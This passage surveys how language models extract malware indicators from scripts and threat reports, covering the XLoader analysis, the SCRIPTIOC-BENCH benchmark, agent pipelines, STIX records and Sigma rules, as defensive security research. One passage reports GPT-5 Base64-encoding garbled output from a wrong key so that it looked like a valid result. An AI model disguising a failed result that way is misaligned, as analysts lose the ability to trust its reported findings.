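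All five models were also old by 2026. But using newer models and giving them room to reason doesn't completely solve the problem. The best model that Kim and colleagues tested on real malicious scripts still missed more than half of the values that depend on a script's own logic.

A language model that works through a cipher in text generates each intermediate value, as it does the characters of a hash, and may carry an error through to the end. If the model can run code, it only has to find the encrypted data, the method and the key, then write a short program to do the arithmetic exactly.

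*Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes using GPT-5 to analyze XLoader, malware that steals information and hides its servers' domain names under at least five layers of encoding and encryption. Bukhteyev, a researcher at Check Point, gave the model a listing of the malware's code and let it write and run Python programs in an isolated environment. After earlier work on decrypting the code itself, the model took about 48 minutes to recover the domain names.

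The model reproduced the ciphers well, but it got stuck twice because it couldn't find part of a key. XLoader's developers had scattered the pieces across the program, and a person had to locate them. At other times it guessed missing keys. Once, when a wrong key produced garbled text, it converted the text to Base64, which made it look like a proper result. Bukhteyev then required the model to cite where in the code it had found each value, and banned cosmetic changes to the output.

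An analyst can check a decrypted domain by rerunning the decoder with the quoted key. Searching the source for the domain won't work, because the source contains only the encrypted version. If the decoder outputs a readable domain, the key is almost certainly right. A wrong key usually produces random bytes, and the chance that 12 random bytes are all characters allowed in a domain name is less than one in a billion.

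Even a correctly decrypted domain may not be malicious. XLoader contains 64 encrypted domain names, and many of them are decoys that hide the real servers. An analyst still has to find out which domains are decoys before blocking any of them.

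## SCRIPTIOC-BENCH: 634 malicious scripts read without running them

Kim and colleagues tested how many indicators models recover from real malware when they can only read the code, unlike GPT-5 in the XLoader analysis, which could write and run programs. Their benchmark, SCRIPTIOC-BENCH, consists of 634 malicious scripts in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript, an older scripting language for Windows. The models had to find URLs, domains, IP addresses and file paths, however the attackers had hidden them.

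About 380 of the scripts come from a public collection of JavaScript malware from 2015 to 2017. Many of these try one download address after another, so they contain nearly three-quarters of all the indicators. The other 250 or so are recent.

Two security experts read the scripts and recorded only the indicators that the script alone determines. They excluded any further addresses a script would request from a server, because reading the code would not reveal them. They used sandbox reports only as a cross-check. To agree on rules, both experts first worked through the same two batches of 32 scripts independently and then resolved their disagreements.

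If malware downloads a file from a legitimate service such as GitHub, SCRIPTIOC-BENCH counts the URL as an indicator but not the service's domain. A model that returns both gets one hit and one false positive. A file path counts only if the script creates, copies, moves or renames the file.

### Three recovery levels

Kim and colleagues sorted the indicators by what it takes to recover them:

| Level | Where the indicator is | Number |
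|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the script as plain text | 858 (33%) |
| Fixed transform | Behind standard operations, such as joining strings or Base64 | 492 (19%) |
| Program-dependent | Behind logic that belongs to this script | 1,230 (48%) |

A decoding program sorted the indicators without running the scripts. It applies a fixed list of reassembly and transcoding operations, up to four layers deep. Reassembly rearranges characters that are already there, for example by joining fragments or reversing a string. Transcoding undoes an encoding such as Base64. Any indicator that appears after these operations is fixed-transform, and all others are program-dependent.

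An invented script of the last kind might contain the numbers 102, 122, 100 and 113, and a loop that subtracts 1 from the first, 2 from the second and so on. The results are 101, 120, 97 and 109, which are the character codes for "exam", the start of `example.net`. No standard decoder has this rule, so the reader has to find the loop and follow it.

### Scores

Kim and colleagues compared ten models with three pattern-matching tools. They prompted each model to give its reasoning, a readable version of the code and then a list of indicators. The models could therefore write down intermediate steps, unlike those that Morales and colleagues tested. An unusable answer, such as one that broke off before the list, counted as an empty list.

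| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.6% | 62.4% | 65.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 66.4% | 65.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9% | 56.4% | 61.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.9% | 47.9% | 49.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 56.5% | 41.0% | 47.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.3% | 26.5% | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| URLExtract, the best pattern tool | 24.9% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 0% |

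Even the two best models missed more than a third of the indicators, and about a third of the indicators they returned were wrong. The scores are slightly inflated because Kim and colleagues ignored the part of a URL after the question mark. When they required the whole URL to match, GPT-5.6 Terra's F1 on URLs fell from 65.0% to 59.4%.

File paths were the hardest type of indicator. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.9% when only the folder had to be right but 61.4% on the full path. Malware tends to use the same few folders, such as the temporary folder, while the file name is often unique to the script and split into pieces.

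The models' lead over pattern matching depends heavily on the old scripts:

| Scripts | Recall, GPT-5.6 Terra | Recall, best pattern tool | F1, GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent JavaScript | 57.2% | 48.6% | 65.2% |
| Recent PowerShell | 59.2% | 48.0% | 57.0% |
| Recent VBScript | 57.0% | 27.3% | 55.0% |
| JavaScript from 2015–2017 | 64.2% | 12.9% | 68.4% |

On recent JavaScript, the model's recall was only about nine percentage points higher than that of URLExtract, a pattern-matching tool, but its precision was much higher, at 76% compared with 22%. A team that analyses current malware can expect an F1 of about 55% to 65% from this model.

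### From one transform to three

Recall depends above all on how much work the indicator takes to reconstruct:

| What recovery takes | Indicators | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct) | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| One reassembly | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 27.8% |
| One transcoding | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Two operations | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
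| Three or more operations | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Following the script's own logic | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |

Errors that add up from step to step explain only part of the decline. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered about 70% of the indicators behind two operations, which is what it would recover if it got each operation right independently 84% of the time. At that rate, it would recover 59% behind three operations and 50% behind four, the most that the decoding program can undo. It actually recovered 19% behind four, or 4 out of 21. With so few indicators, the exact figure isn't reliable, but the models seem to have trouble keeping track of a sequence as well as carrying out its steps.

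Loops were the hardest kind of program logic. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 9% of the indicators that a script builds in a loop, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 17%. In a loop like the one that produces "exam", the model has to repeat the same calculation for every character and keep track of its position.

The old scripts also considerably raise the overall figures for program-dependent indicators. In recent JavaScript, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 11% of these indicators and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13%.

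The decoding program and a pattern matcher can by definition find every direct and fixed-transform indicator, 52% of the total, without a model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro then added the 46% of program-dependent indicators it found, recall would rise from 66% to about 74%. Kim and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it would bring in many harmless strings that somebody has to filter out. But it would prevent avoidable misses, such as the roughly one quarter of plain-text indicators that GPT-5.6 Terra overlooked in the PowerShell scripts.

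### Long scripts, unusable answers and refusals

The recent JavaScript files average 326,000 tokens, about 24 times the length of the old ones. When a script was too long for a model, Kim and colleagues had the model read it in pieces and take notes on each, then write its answer from the notes alone. Under their settings, Qwen3 8B can read about 18,000 tokens of code at a time, so it would read an average recent JavaScript file in 18 pieces, with at most 1,500 tokens of notes on each. If an encrypted address is in one piece and its key is in another, the model has to copy both exactly into its notes before it can tell that they belong together.

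Recall on indicators that the pattern tool had missed generally fell as scripts got longer. This adds to the evidence that length causes errors but doesn't prove it, since longer scripts may also be more heavily obfuscated. The large Qwen3-Coder model finished nearly all its answers and still found fewer of these indicators in long scripts, so an answer that looks complete can still be missing indicators.

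Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to give a usable answer for a quarter of all scripts and for 56% of the recent JavaScript. It often began a sensible analysis and then broke off. Qwen3 8B more often got stuck repeating the same explanation. Raising the models' output limit often didn't help.

An unusable answer does less harm than a silent miss, because a program can detect it and send the script to another model or to an analyst. That works only if the pipeline records the failure. If it stores an empty list instead, the script will appear to contain no indicators.

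Kim and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but excluded them because both models refused to process the scripts. Anthropic's models are cautious about malicious code because a request to decode malware can come from a defender or from someone who wants to reuse the code. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, did extract indicators in *A SoK for SoCs*, but from sandbox logs, which contain no code to reuse. Security teams should test a model on their own samples before relying on it, and have a second model ready because providers can change what their models refuse.

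### Ten types of false positive

Kim and colleagues wrote a program that assigns every wrong answer to one of ten types. The examples are theirs:

| Type | Example of a wrong answer | Can it be traced to the script? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | An IP address listed as a domain | Yes |
| Malformed copy | `htps:/a.co` for `https://a.co` | Yes |
| Wrong level of detail | `a.b.com/x` for `a.b.com/x/y` | Yes |
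| Near-copy | `sports.ca` for `24sports.ca` | Yes |
| Harmless public service | `ifconfig.me/ip`, which tells a computer its own address | Yes |
| Other text from the script | `fileserver` | Yes |
| Copy from the prompt | `cdn.example.test` | No |
| Generic placeholder | `192.168.1.1` | No |
| Invalid string | `maa1` | No |
| Unexplained but plausible | `downprofits[.]ru` | No |

In the terms used so far, near-copies, malformed copies and answers at the wrong level of detail are altered indicators, and public services and other text from the script are misjudged ones. The four types that can't be traced are mostly hallucinated, although the last of these may include badly garbled versions of real indicators. It could also include a correct answer that both experts overlooked, because a hidden indicator doesn't appear in the script as plain text either.

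The prompt contained sample indicators to show the format, and the smallest models, including Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, often returned one of these samples when they couldn't recover a hidden address. Within the Qwen3-Coder family, such copies made up 53% of the 80-billion-parameter model's false positives, compared with about 8% for the 480-billion-parameter model.

A program can easily remove these errors by deleting every string in the output that also appears in the prompt, unless the script contains it too. It also helps if the samples in the prompt can't be real, as with `cdn.example.test`, because nobody can register a domain ending in `.test`.

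GPT-5.6 Terra and the Gemini models made fewer errors of this kind. Many of their false positives were near-copies or had the wrong level of detail. On indicators that were harder to recover, these models more often returned plausible names with no visible origin.

### Why fewer errors can take longer to review

A model that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them for the analyst to find. Suppose a weak model returns 60 wrong strings and a strong one returns 30. A program can delete 50 of the weak model's errors because they are copies from the prompt, internal addresses or invalid strings, which leaves 10 for the analyst. The program can delete only 5 of the strong model's errors, so the analyst has to find the other 25 among the correct answers.

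Each of the 25 also takes longer to check, because searching the script doesn't help with hidden strings. An analyst has to decode the string again to find out whether the domain is `sports.ca` or `24sports.ca`, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If the longer name does appear in plain text, a careless search for `sports.ca` will match part of it and seem to confirm the wrong domain.

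An overlooked near-copy could lead defenders to block a harmless domain and leave the attackers' domain open, as could the suspected typing errors in CISA's list.

Rerunning the decoder, as with XLoader's domains, would catch most near-copies if the model also returned the encoded string, the operations and any key. It would not show that `ifconfig.me` is harmless, because that takes judgement.

### String tools and extra training

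Kim and colleagues tried two ways of improving Qwen3 8B. In one, the model could call small programs that decode Base64, join or reverse strings, apply XOR and so on. It could use these tools on any string but could not run the script.

The tools raised recall on direct indicators from 67% to 73%, which is surprising because these indicators need no decoding. Kim and colleagues think that working with strings from the script kept the model closer to the script's contents. The model also copied much less from the prompt. Recall fell on fixed-transform indicators, which the tools were made for, partly because the extra steps led to more unusable answers. The model had not been trained to use the tools, and a decoder helps only if the model gives it the right string.

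The other method trained the model on 1,100 more scripts from the old JavaScript collection, together with harmless ones. The model first learned from 1,823 worked answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then was trained further using a program to score its answers, as in *Minerva*.

The scoring had to prevent the model from simply listing everything. When an answer contained both correct and wrong indicators, the program reduced its score for recall:

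score for recall = recall ÷ (1 + 0.65 × number of false positives)

An answer with every true indicator and no errors scores 1. The same answer with two false positives scores 1 ÷ 2.3, or 0.43. The model also loses points if all its indicators are wrong, and loses more if the script contains no indicators. Rules like these teach a model to leave out doubtful indicators, which works better for building a blocklist than for threat hunting.

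Training raised recall on fixed-transform indicators from 17% to 22%. Most of the gain came from simple reassembly, where recall rose from 28% to 38%. Training and tools together raised precision on the whole benchmark from 31% to 48%.

Recall on program-dependent indicators stayed between 1% and 3% in every version. The tools can reverse a known operation, but they can't follow a loop or identify which function changes a variable. Kim and colleagues tested the tools with only one small model. GPT-5.6 Terra already follows some program logic by itself, so it might gain much more from accurate tools.

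### Memory and newer models

The old JavaScript collection has been public for years, so the models may have seen its scripts, or articles listing their domains, during training. The recent scripts are a better test because Kim and colleagues collected them after the training cutoff of every model except GPT-5.6 Terra.

Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 52% of program-dependent indicators in the old JavaScript and 13% in the recent JavaScript. Memorization could explain some of this difference, but the recent files are also far longer, and many old ones, such as Emotet's, follow a regular pattern that is easy to learn. The results can't separate these causes. If memorization did help, the scores on recent scripts are closer to what a defender would get with new malware.

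Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.6. Newer models may well score higher, particularly on long chains of operations. Kim and colleagues plan a public leaderboard, regularly updated with new models and new malware, which would show how fast performance is changing.

### Agents that can decode and run code

Kim and colleagues wanted to measure what a model can find by reading, so they didn't let any model execute code. A working system can run code. In November 2024, Google described a case in which Gemini wrote a Python decoder for an obfuscated script, ran the decoder in an isolated environment and recovered a hidden URL. Gemini then looked the URL up in Google's threat intelligence and linked it to a group that had impersonated the Security Service of Ukraine.

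Toda and Mori (2026) tested an agent system, CHASE, on a larger scale. It looks for malware in PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. A supervising model plans the analysis and gives tasks to two smaller models. One decodes strings and runs pieces of code in isolation, for at most a minute at a time. The other downloads whatever the code would have fetched and looks up addresses.

In one package, the decoding model decoded a Base64 command that contained a Dropbox URL. The supervisor then changed its plan and requested a check of the URL, which seven VirusTotal vendors had flagged. About 40% of the malicious packages use Fernet encryption. In an example from Toda and Mori, the key is next to the encrypted code, so a tool can decrypt the code in one step.

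CHASE also reduces the need for models to copy strings, which they might do wrongly. To check a downloaded file on VirusTotal, a model would normally have to copy the file's hash from one tool's output into another tool. CHASE has a single tool that downloads the file, computes the hash and looks it up, so the model only supplies the URL.

Toda and Mori ran the system on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. On the first attempt it identified 492 of the malicious ones, timed out on the other 8, and raised 2 false alarms. Every package that timed out finished with a correct result within two more attempts. The median analysis took four and a half minutes.

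The two assisting models are versions of Qwen3 8B, the model that recovered almost no program-dependent indicators with string tools. Running code and having a larger model plan the work probably explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. The 98% recall is for flagging malicious packages, not extracting indicators. A package that decrypts hidden code and executes it during installation is suspicious enough to flag, even if the system never identifies where that code connects. Three security professionals compared CHASE's reports on three packages with the source code and gave them average accuracy scores of 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5.

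Google now sells a more advanced system. Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence*, describe how it decoded a backdoor called SELFDRIVE and extracted the server name `api[.]vtqgo0729ilnmyxs9q[.]com`. The agent then compared its findings with existing sandbox results. Errors in a random string like this are hard to see, but a recorded connection to exactly the same name would confirm it. However, Google already had the file in its database, so the agent didn't have to rely on its own decoding. Google also selected this example and gives no error rate.

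A sandbox helps less with malware that detects it. For XLoader, Bukhteyev connected GPT-5 to a debugger, a tool that can pause a program at any instruction and show what is in memory. The model chose where to pause and read out two keys, which took 39 tool calls and about nine minutes. It then used the keys to write a script that unpacked the sample. The script failed on other versions of XLoader until a person adjusted it.

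Little of the research on security agents deals with malware. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) covers just two systems that detect it. One, MAD-AGENT, gives its models access to static analysis, a sandbox and threat intelligence.

Even with tools, agents still have difficulty with larger programs. Columbia DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* gives agents compiled programs without their readable source code and with up to 44 kinds of protection against analysis. Experts wrote the 19 underlying programs for the test and kept them private, so no model can have seen them. The best agent scored 61.4% on average and solved 31.5% of the programs completely.

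In SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), models had to repeat, in eight stages, a real investigation of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005. New evidence kept proving earlier conclusions wrong. Only two of six model families finished, and both made real errors. An analyst working with indicators can also have an early conclusion proved wrong, for instance when a domain from an early stage of decoding turns out to be a decoy.

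None of these tests measures what share of a script's indicators an agent recovers. A direct way to measure this would be to give the same model the 634 scripts twice, once with permission to run code and once without.

Running code also creates risks that reading it doesn't. The agent has to keep the malware away from the company's network and, where possible, should run only the decoding part. If it fetches the next stage from the attackers' server, as CHASE does, they may learn from the request that somebody is analysing their malware. An analyst investigating a targeted attack may want to approve each download, while a service that scans thousands of public packages can probably accept the risk.

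## The conversion of indicators into shared records and detection rules

Before security software can use an extracted indicator, it must be written in a format the software can read. This may be a STIX record, which organisations exchange, or a detection rule, which is used to search logs. Language models can write both. A program can quickly check whether the result follows the rules of the format, but that check doesn't compare the content with the source.

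### A STIX indicator

Suppose a report says that a backdoor connected to `updates.example.net` from 9 February 2026. An invented STIX record for the domain might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--7c1f0e52-3b9a-4d68-9a41-2f6e8c5d1b07",
  "created": "2026-03-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-03-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
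  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'updates.example.net']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-02-09T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-05-31T00:00:00Z"
}
```

The `pattern` is the test that the recipient's software applies, and it contains the indicator itself. This one matches only the domain name `updates.example.net`. The `pattern_type` names the language the test is written in. The `id` lets other records refer to this one, and the last two fields give the period in which a match is meaningful.

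STIX requires a start date (`valid_from`) for each indicator but not an end date. If a report doesn't say when the attackers used a domain, a model still has to fill in `valid_from` and may invent a plausible date. It would be safer to use the report's publication date and explain the choice in the indicator's description.

The backdoor has its own record, and a third record, of type "indicates", links the domain to the backdoor. Another type, "based-on", links an indicator to the observation it came from. As DZone points out, this preserves the reason for the verdict.

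### Valid records with wrong values

Peterson (2025), in *Trust But Verify*, tested whether models can convert indicators into STIX without changing them. The SANS Technology Institute's *Research Review Journal* (2026) also features the study, which is student research. Peterson used 200 indicators (MD5 hashes, URLs and IPv4 addresses) and two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

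Every output was valid STIX, but the models didn't always preserve the indicators. Gemini did better overall, but both models often left out hashes or put them into the pattern incorrectly.

The errors were also inconsistent, which Peterson considers a major obstacle to using the models in practice. If a model always labelled MD5 hashes as SHA-1, a short program could correct the whole file, but when the errors follow no rule, somebody has to compare every record with the original.

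This conversion requires no judgement, because the indicators were already in a list and a few lines of ordinary code can put each one into a template without changing a character. The study is therefore good evidence against using a model for this conversion, but weaker evidence against using models to interpret reports.

Newer models also seem to copy indicators more reliably. In one experiment in *A SoK for SoCs*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 converted analysts' findings on four intrusions into STIX. A standard STIX library could read every file, and every file contained all the indicators the models had received. However, with only four intrusions, the test could easily have missed a rare copying error.

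### Why a wrong hash is hard to notice

A program can detect a missing character in an MD5 hash by counting, but it can't tell from the hash alone that a 7 should have been a 1, because any 32 hexadecimal characters could be an MD5 hash. Errors are easier to detect in text with redundancy, where some parts can be predicted from the rest. A reader can correct "the maliciuos file" because most strings of letters aren't words, and a program can use the checksum in a Bitcoin address to detect a wrong character.

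Hashes are also long. Suppose a model copies each character correctly with probability 0.999, and that errors are independent. It then copies a whole SHA-256 hash, which has 64 characters, correctly with probability

0.999⁶⁴ = 0.94

About one hash in sixteen is wrong. For a long list, even a much more accurate model isn't good enough:

| Accuracy per character | One SHA-256 hash correct | All of 100 hashes correct |
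|---|---|---|
| 99% | 53% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 53% |
| 99.999% | 99.94% | 94% |

Real errors aren't independent, because a model writes tokens of several characters and can lose its place. If two hashes in a list share a few characters, the model might start with one and finish with the other. The result has the right length and consists entirely of text from the report, but no file has that hash.

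If a wrong digit in an IP address leads to somebody else's server being blocked, a complaint may reveal the mistake, but a wrong hash almost certainly matches nothing, so nobody complains.

### Letting code copy the values

The simplest remedy is to have a program find and number the candidate indicators, so that the model can refer to them by number instead of writing out their values. If the model answers "2: malicious, password stealer", the program inserts the second hash from its list. LANCE's fixed list of candidates also makes this approach possible.

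The other remedy is an exact-match check. The model writes out the indicators, and a program undoes any defanging and rejects every string that the source doesn't contain. The program must compare complete strings, or it would accept `example.net/a` when the source contains only `example.net/a/load.php`.

| Error | Model returns a number | Exact-match check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed character in a hash | Prevents it | Catches it |
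| Invented domain | Prevents it | Catches it |
| Indicator left out | Shows it, if the model must answer for every number | Misses it |
| Hash attached to the wrong file | Misses it | Misses it |
| Harmless domain called malicious | Misses it | Misses it |
| Typing error in the report | Misses it | Misses it |
| Address decoded correctly from hidden text | Leaves it out, since it isn't on the list | Wrongly rejects it |

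A model can also return the wrong number. The record then pairs a genuine hash with another file's description, and searching the source would not reveal the error.

Kaplan, Brandl and Wagner took the idea further in *IntelMQ AI*. They work on IntelMQ, free software that more than 600 security teams use to process lists of incidents and indicators. For a new list, the model configures or writes a parser, a small program that reads the list and puts each column into the right field. The parser moves all the values, so the model doesn't handle the entries itself.

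The models could recognise a file's format, such as which character separates the columns, but they were bad at assigning the columns to fields. They confused source with destination, used field names that don't exist and invented settings. Asking once for a complete parser didn't work either, so Kaplan and colleagues moved to agents, which can run the code and correct it.

A parser that confuses source with destination could put the victim's address in the attacker's field on every line. The addresses would still pass an exact-match check because they would be exact copies. But the parser makes the same mistake every time, so a person who checks a few lines will probably find it, and one correction fixes the whole list. This makes the mistake easier to find and fix than errors like those Peterson found, which are scattered unpredictably.

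Kaplan and colleagues also tried free text. They check the type of each value, which stops a model from putting a domain in an IP address field but not from choosing a harmless domain. They joke about a model that mistakes Project Zero, Google's team that finds software flaws, for a new group of attackers and recommends blocking `google.com`.

### Links that the findings don't support

The STIX files in *A SoK for SoCs* contained every indicator, but many of the connections between records were wrong. The models had to link each program to the attack technique it served and each file hash to its program. The analysts' findings supported 38 such links.

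| Model | Links in the files | Correct | Unsupported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 34 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 38 | 29 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 73 | 38 | 35 | 0 |

Nearly half of GLM 5.2's links had no support. Sometimes a model linked a hash to the right program and also to others. If one of those is ransomware, a company that finds a file with that hash may respond to a ransomware attack that isn't happening.

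The models also had to classify each program as malware or as a legitimate tool that the attackers had misused. All three got 19 of 21 right. This distinction matters to recipients because they can block malware immediately, but their own administrators may use the legitimate tools every day.

*A SoK for SoCs* proposes that each link should cite the finding it is based on. A program could then reject links without a source, and an analyst could read the finding instead of the whole report. The analyst would still have to judge whether the finding supports the link.

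### SentinelOne's pipeline from report to graph

SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes a system whose main output is such links. The paper is by the research team of a company that sells security software, and it presents the work as preliminary.

The system works in three phases. First, a program removes menus, scripts and other clutter from a web page, leaving the text. Second, a language model extracts domains and IP addresses, extracts file hashes, and reconstructs the attackers' actions in chronological order, each as a separate task. Third, the model links each indicator to the actions that involved it.

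SentinelOne acknowledges that pattern matching can accurately extract indicators with a fixed form, such as hashes and IP addresses. It still has a language model extract them because it wants only some of them. For example, the model should leave out the hash of a legitimate program that the attackers used to load their malware. But a pattern-matching script could extract and number all the indicators, and the model could then select the relevant ones by number, without the risk of copying them incorrectly.

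Such errors did affect the hashes, at least as omissions. Some reports list several kinds of hash for the same file in one table row, and the models missed indicators in these dense tables. Pattern matching works best here because it can find the strings without interpreting the table.

The model is more useful for adding context. It fills in 12 attributes, including what a server did and at what stage of the attack. One of them, `is_compromised`, records whether a domain belongs to the attackers or to a victim whose site they hacked, a distinction that LANCE's two labels couldn't express.

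SentinelOne tells the model to grade its evidence as high for an explicit statement, medium for a strong implication, and low for a weak hint. The model must ignore low-graded evidence and write "None" if no value has enough support. Without the "None" option, it would have to guess, and the guess would look the same in the record as a fact from the report.

An analyst still has to check how a model uses the "None" option. Some models write "None" when the report does give the answer, and others fill in values without evidence. SentinelOne measures these errors separately, which is sensible because a hunting team might prefer a model that fills in too much, while a team that blocks automatically might prefer one that leaves too much out.

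The test data had 343 indicators and 1,859 labelled attributes. Analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report, and the models took about 3.3 minutes. That makes the models roughly 12 times as fast, although SentinelOne reports a speedup of more than 18 times, perhaps by averaging the five models' individual speedups. The comparison covers only the indicators each model found, and it doesn't include the time an analyst needs to check the output.

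SentinelOne also gives the finished graphs a "Correctness Score", which measures whether the sequences of actions are free of loops, whether everything is connected, and whether the technique numbers exist in ATT&CK. These checks are useful, but they resemble the test for valid STIX in that a graph could link every domain to the wrong action and still score well.

### From cloud reports to detection rules

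A list of indicators tells software which values to look for. A detection rule can also describe what the attacker did. Sigma is an open format for such rules, and converters translate it into the query languages of different log-search products, such as Splunk. Here is an invented rule for Amazon's cloud:

```
title: Stored secret read from a listed address
logsource:
  product: aws
  service: cloudtrail
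detection:
  call:
    eventSource: secretsmanager.amazonaws.com
    eventName: GetSecretValue
  address:
    sourceIPAddress: 203.0.113.45
  condition: call and address
level: high
```

The `logsource` is CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in a customer's account. The rule raises an alarm only if a specific API call, a request to read a stored password or key, comes from the listed address.

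Schwartz, Benshimol and colleagues (2024), in *LLMCloudHunter*, used GPT-4o to write Sigma rules from reports on attacks in Amazon's cloud. Their system works like this:

1. A program converts the web page into text, and GPT-4o transcribes the images and puts the results back where the images were.
2. In each paragraph, the model looks for API calls that the report names. It does this several times, and the system keeps only the calls that appear often enough.
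3. In paragraphs that name a call, the model also looks for implied ones. If the attackers "synced" a storage folder, for example, they must have listed its contents and downloaded files.
4. The model matches the calls to ATT&CK techniques and writes rules.
5. The system merges overlapping rules and removes duplicates.
6. The model extracts IP addresses and user agents, the identification strings that software sends, from the whole report and adds them to the rules.

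In step 3, the system discards every paragraph that names no API call, so it can't use paragraphs that describe an action only in ordinary words.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the system on 12 reports. The published version, *LLMCloudHunter* (2025), used 20:

| | 12 reports | 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| API calls, precision | 92% | 83% |
| API calls, recall | 98% | 99% |
| Indicators, precision | 99% | 99% |
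| Indicators, recall | 98% | 97% |
| Rules that convert into a Splunk query | 99.18% | 99.18% |

The scores for indicators are excellent, but the task was easy because the system extracts only IP addresses and user agents, and pattern matching already finds nearly all IP addresses. One of the 12 reports contained 67 of the 103 indicators, so the average mostly reflects that report.

Precision on API calls was lower in the larger test, where about one call in six was wrong. The earlier score may have been too high because the researchers used the first 12 reports for both development and testing.

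They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the step that reads images, recall on everything the system extracts fell by about 15 percentage points. SentinelOne's pipeline reads only text and would miss the information in images. Without the separate steps for API calls and techniques, precision fell by about 31 points and recall by 23, so having the model extract first and write rules afterwards helped considerably.

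### Rules that run and rules that work

In the test on 12 reports, 121 of 122 rules converted into Splunk queries. The researchers judged the logic correct in all 122 rules, but the severity level correct in only 92. A wrong level can put a serious alert at the bottom of an analyst's queue.

A rule that converts successfully can run but may still miss an attack. If a model writes `sourceIP` where the log has `sourceIPAddress`, the query may run without an error and never match. A rule can also match harmless activity. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate step 6 with a rule that matches either a listed IP address or a user agent containing "Mozilla/5.0". Nearly every web browser sends that text, so the rule would trigger an alert whenever someone made the API call it covers from an ordinary browser.

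People also make mistakes when they write detection rules. Rajendran (2026) examined more than 2,000 rules for cloud services from two large public collections and found significant defects in one in three. Some rules referred to log fields that don't exist, and AI-generated rules had the same defect. A model's rules therefore don't have to be perfect to match what teams already use, but a team should test every rule, whether a person or a model wrote it.

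Adding IP addresses also narrows what a rule can detect. One of LLMCloudHunter's rules detects downloads of a file in which the tool Terraform stores secrets, but only when the request comes from one of four addresses. If the attackers do the same from a fifth address, the rule misses it. The rule lists engineers and automated systems that use Terraform as possible sources of false alarms, but these are unlikely to connect from the attackers' addresses, so the warning better suits a rule without the address condition. A team could keep both versions, one with the addresses for urgent alarms and one without them for hunting.

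A better test is to run the rule on logs of an attack. *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft benchmark by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, uses this approach. They emulate attacks on Linux machines and cloud services, so they know what the logs contain. An AI agent reads threat reports, examines the structure of the logs, tries out queries and writes rules. It can look up the field names, so it has less need to guess them.

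Reports are difficult to convert into rules because they describe attacks in general terms, while rules need exact values in exact fields, according to *From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) presents AutoSigma, which addresses this by finding the most similar rule templates and having a model complete them. A model then judges whether the rule fits the report, and the system repeats the process if it doesn't. The templates help with field names, but the judging model may misread a report in the same way as the model that wrote the rule.

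### Errors after sharing

A record that a company shares may reveal who the victim was. In *A SoK for SoCs*, 17 of the 18 practitioners surveyed named the exposure of private information as a problem. The researchers therefore tested whether models could remove a victim's details from incident reports. They inserted 92 invented names, addresses and similar details into four reports.

When instructed to put privacy first, GPT-5.5 removed 91 of the 92 victim details, but also 50 values that identified nobody. When instructed to keep the report useful, it removed only 21 such values but missed 10 victim details. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in both cases, with one unnecessary removal and no misses under the first instruction, and 12 unnecessary removals and 8 misses under the second. The model can't tell the victim's server from the attacker's by the form of the address, because both have the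 same kind. If it removes the attacker's address instead of the victim's, the recipients lose the indicator and learn the victim's address.

Recipients often load shared indicators straight into blocklists. If a harmless domain is on one company's list, it causes trouble only there, and somebody can remove it. If the company shares the domain with 400 others, it can cause false alarms at all of them. *A SoK for SoCs* therefore treats a false indicator as worse than a missed one, which loses one chance of detection. But a missed indicator can also affect every recipient. If a model drops a hash from the shared record, or changes one character of it, none of the 400 companies can use it to find the file.

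If two recipients republish the domain without naming the source, a third company may count one mistake as two independent reports, as can happen with copied forum posts.

A sender can mark a STIX record as revoked, and recipients use the `id` to identify which record that is. This works only if their software keeps the record and processes updates. A company that copied only the domain into its firewall has no `id` to match against the revocation, so the domain stays blocked until someone reports the problem.
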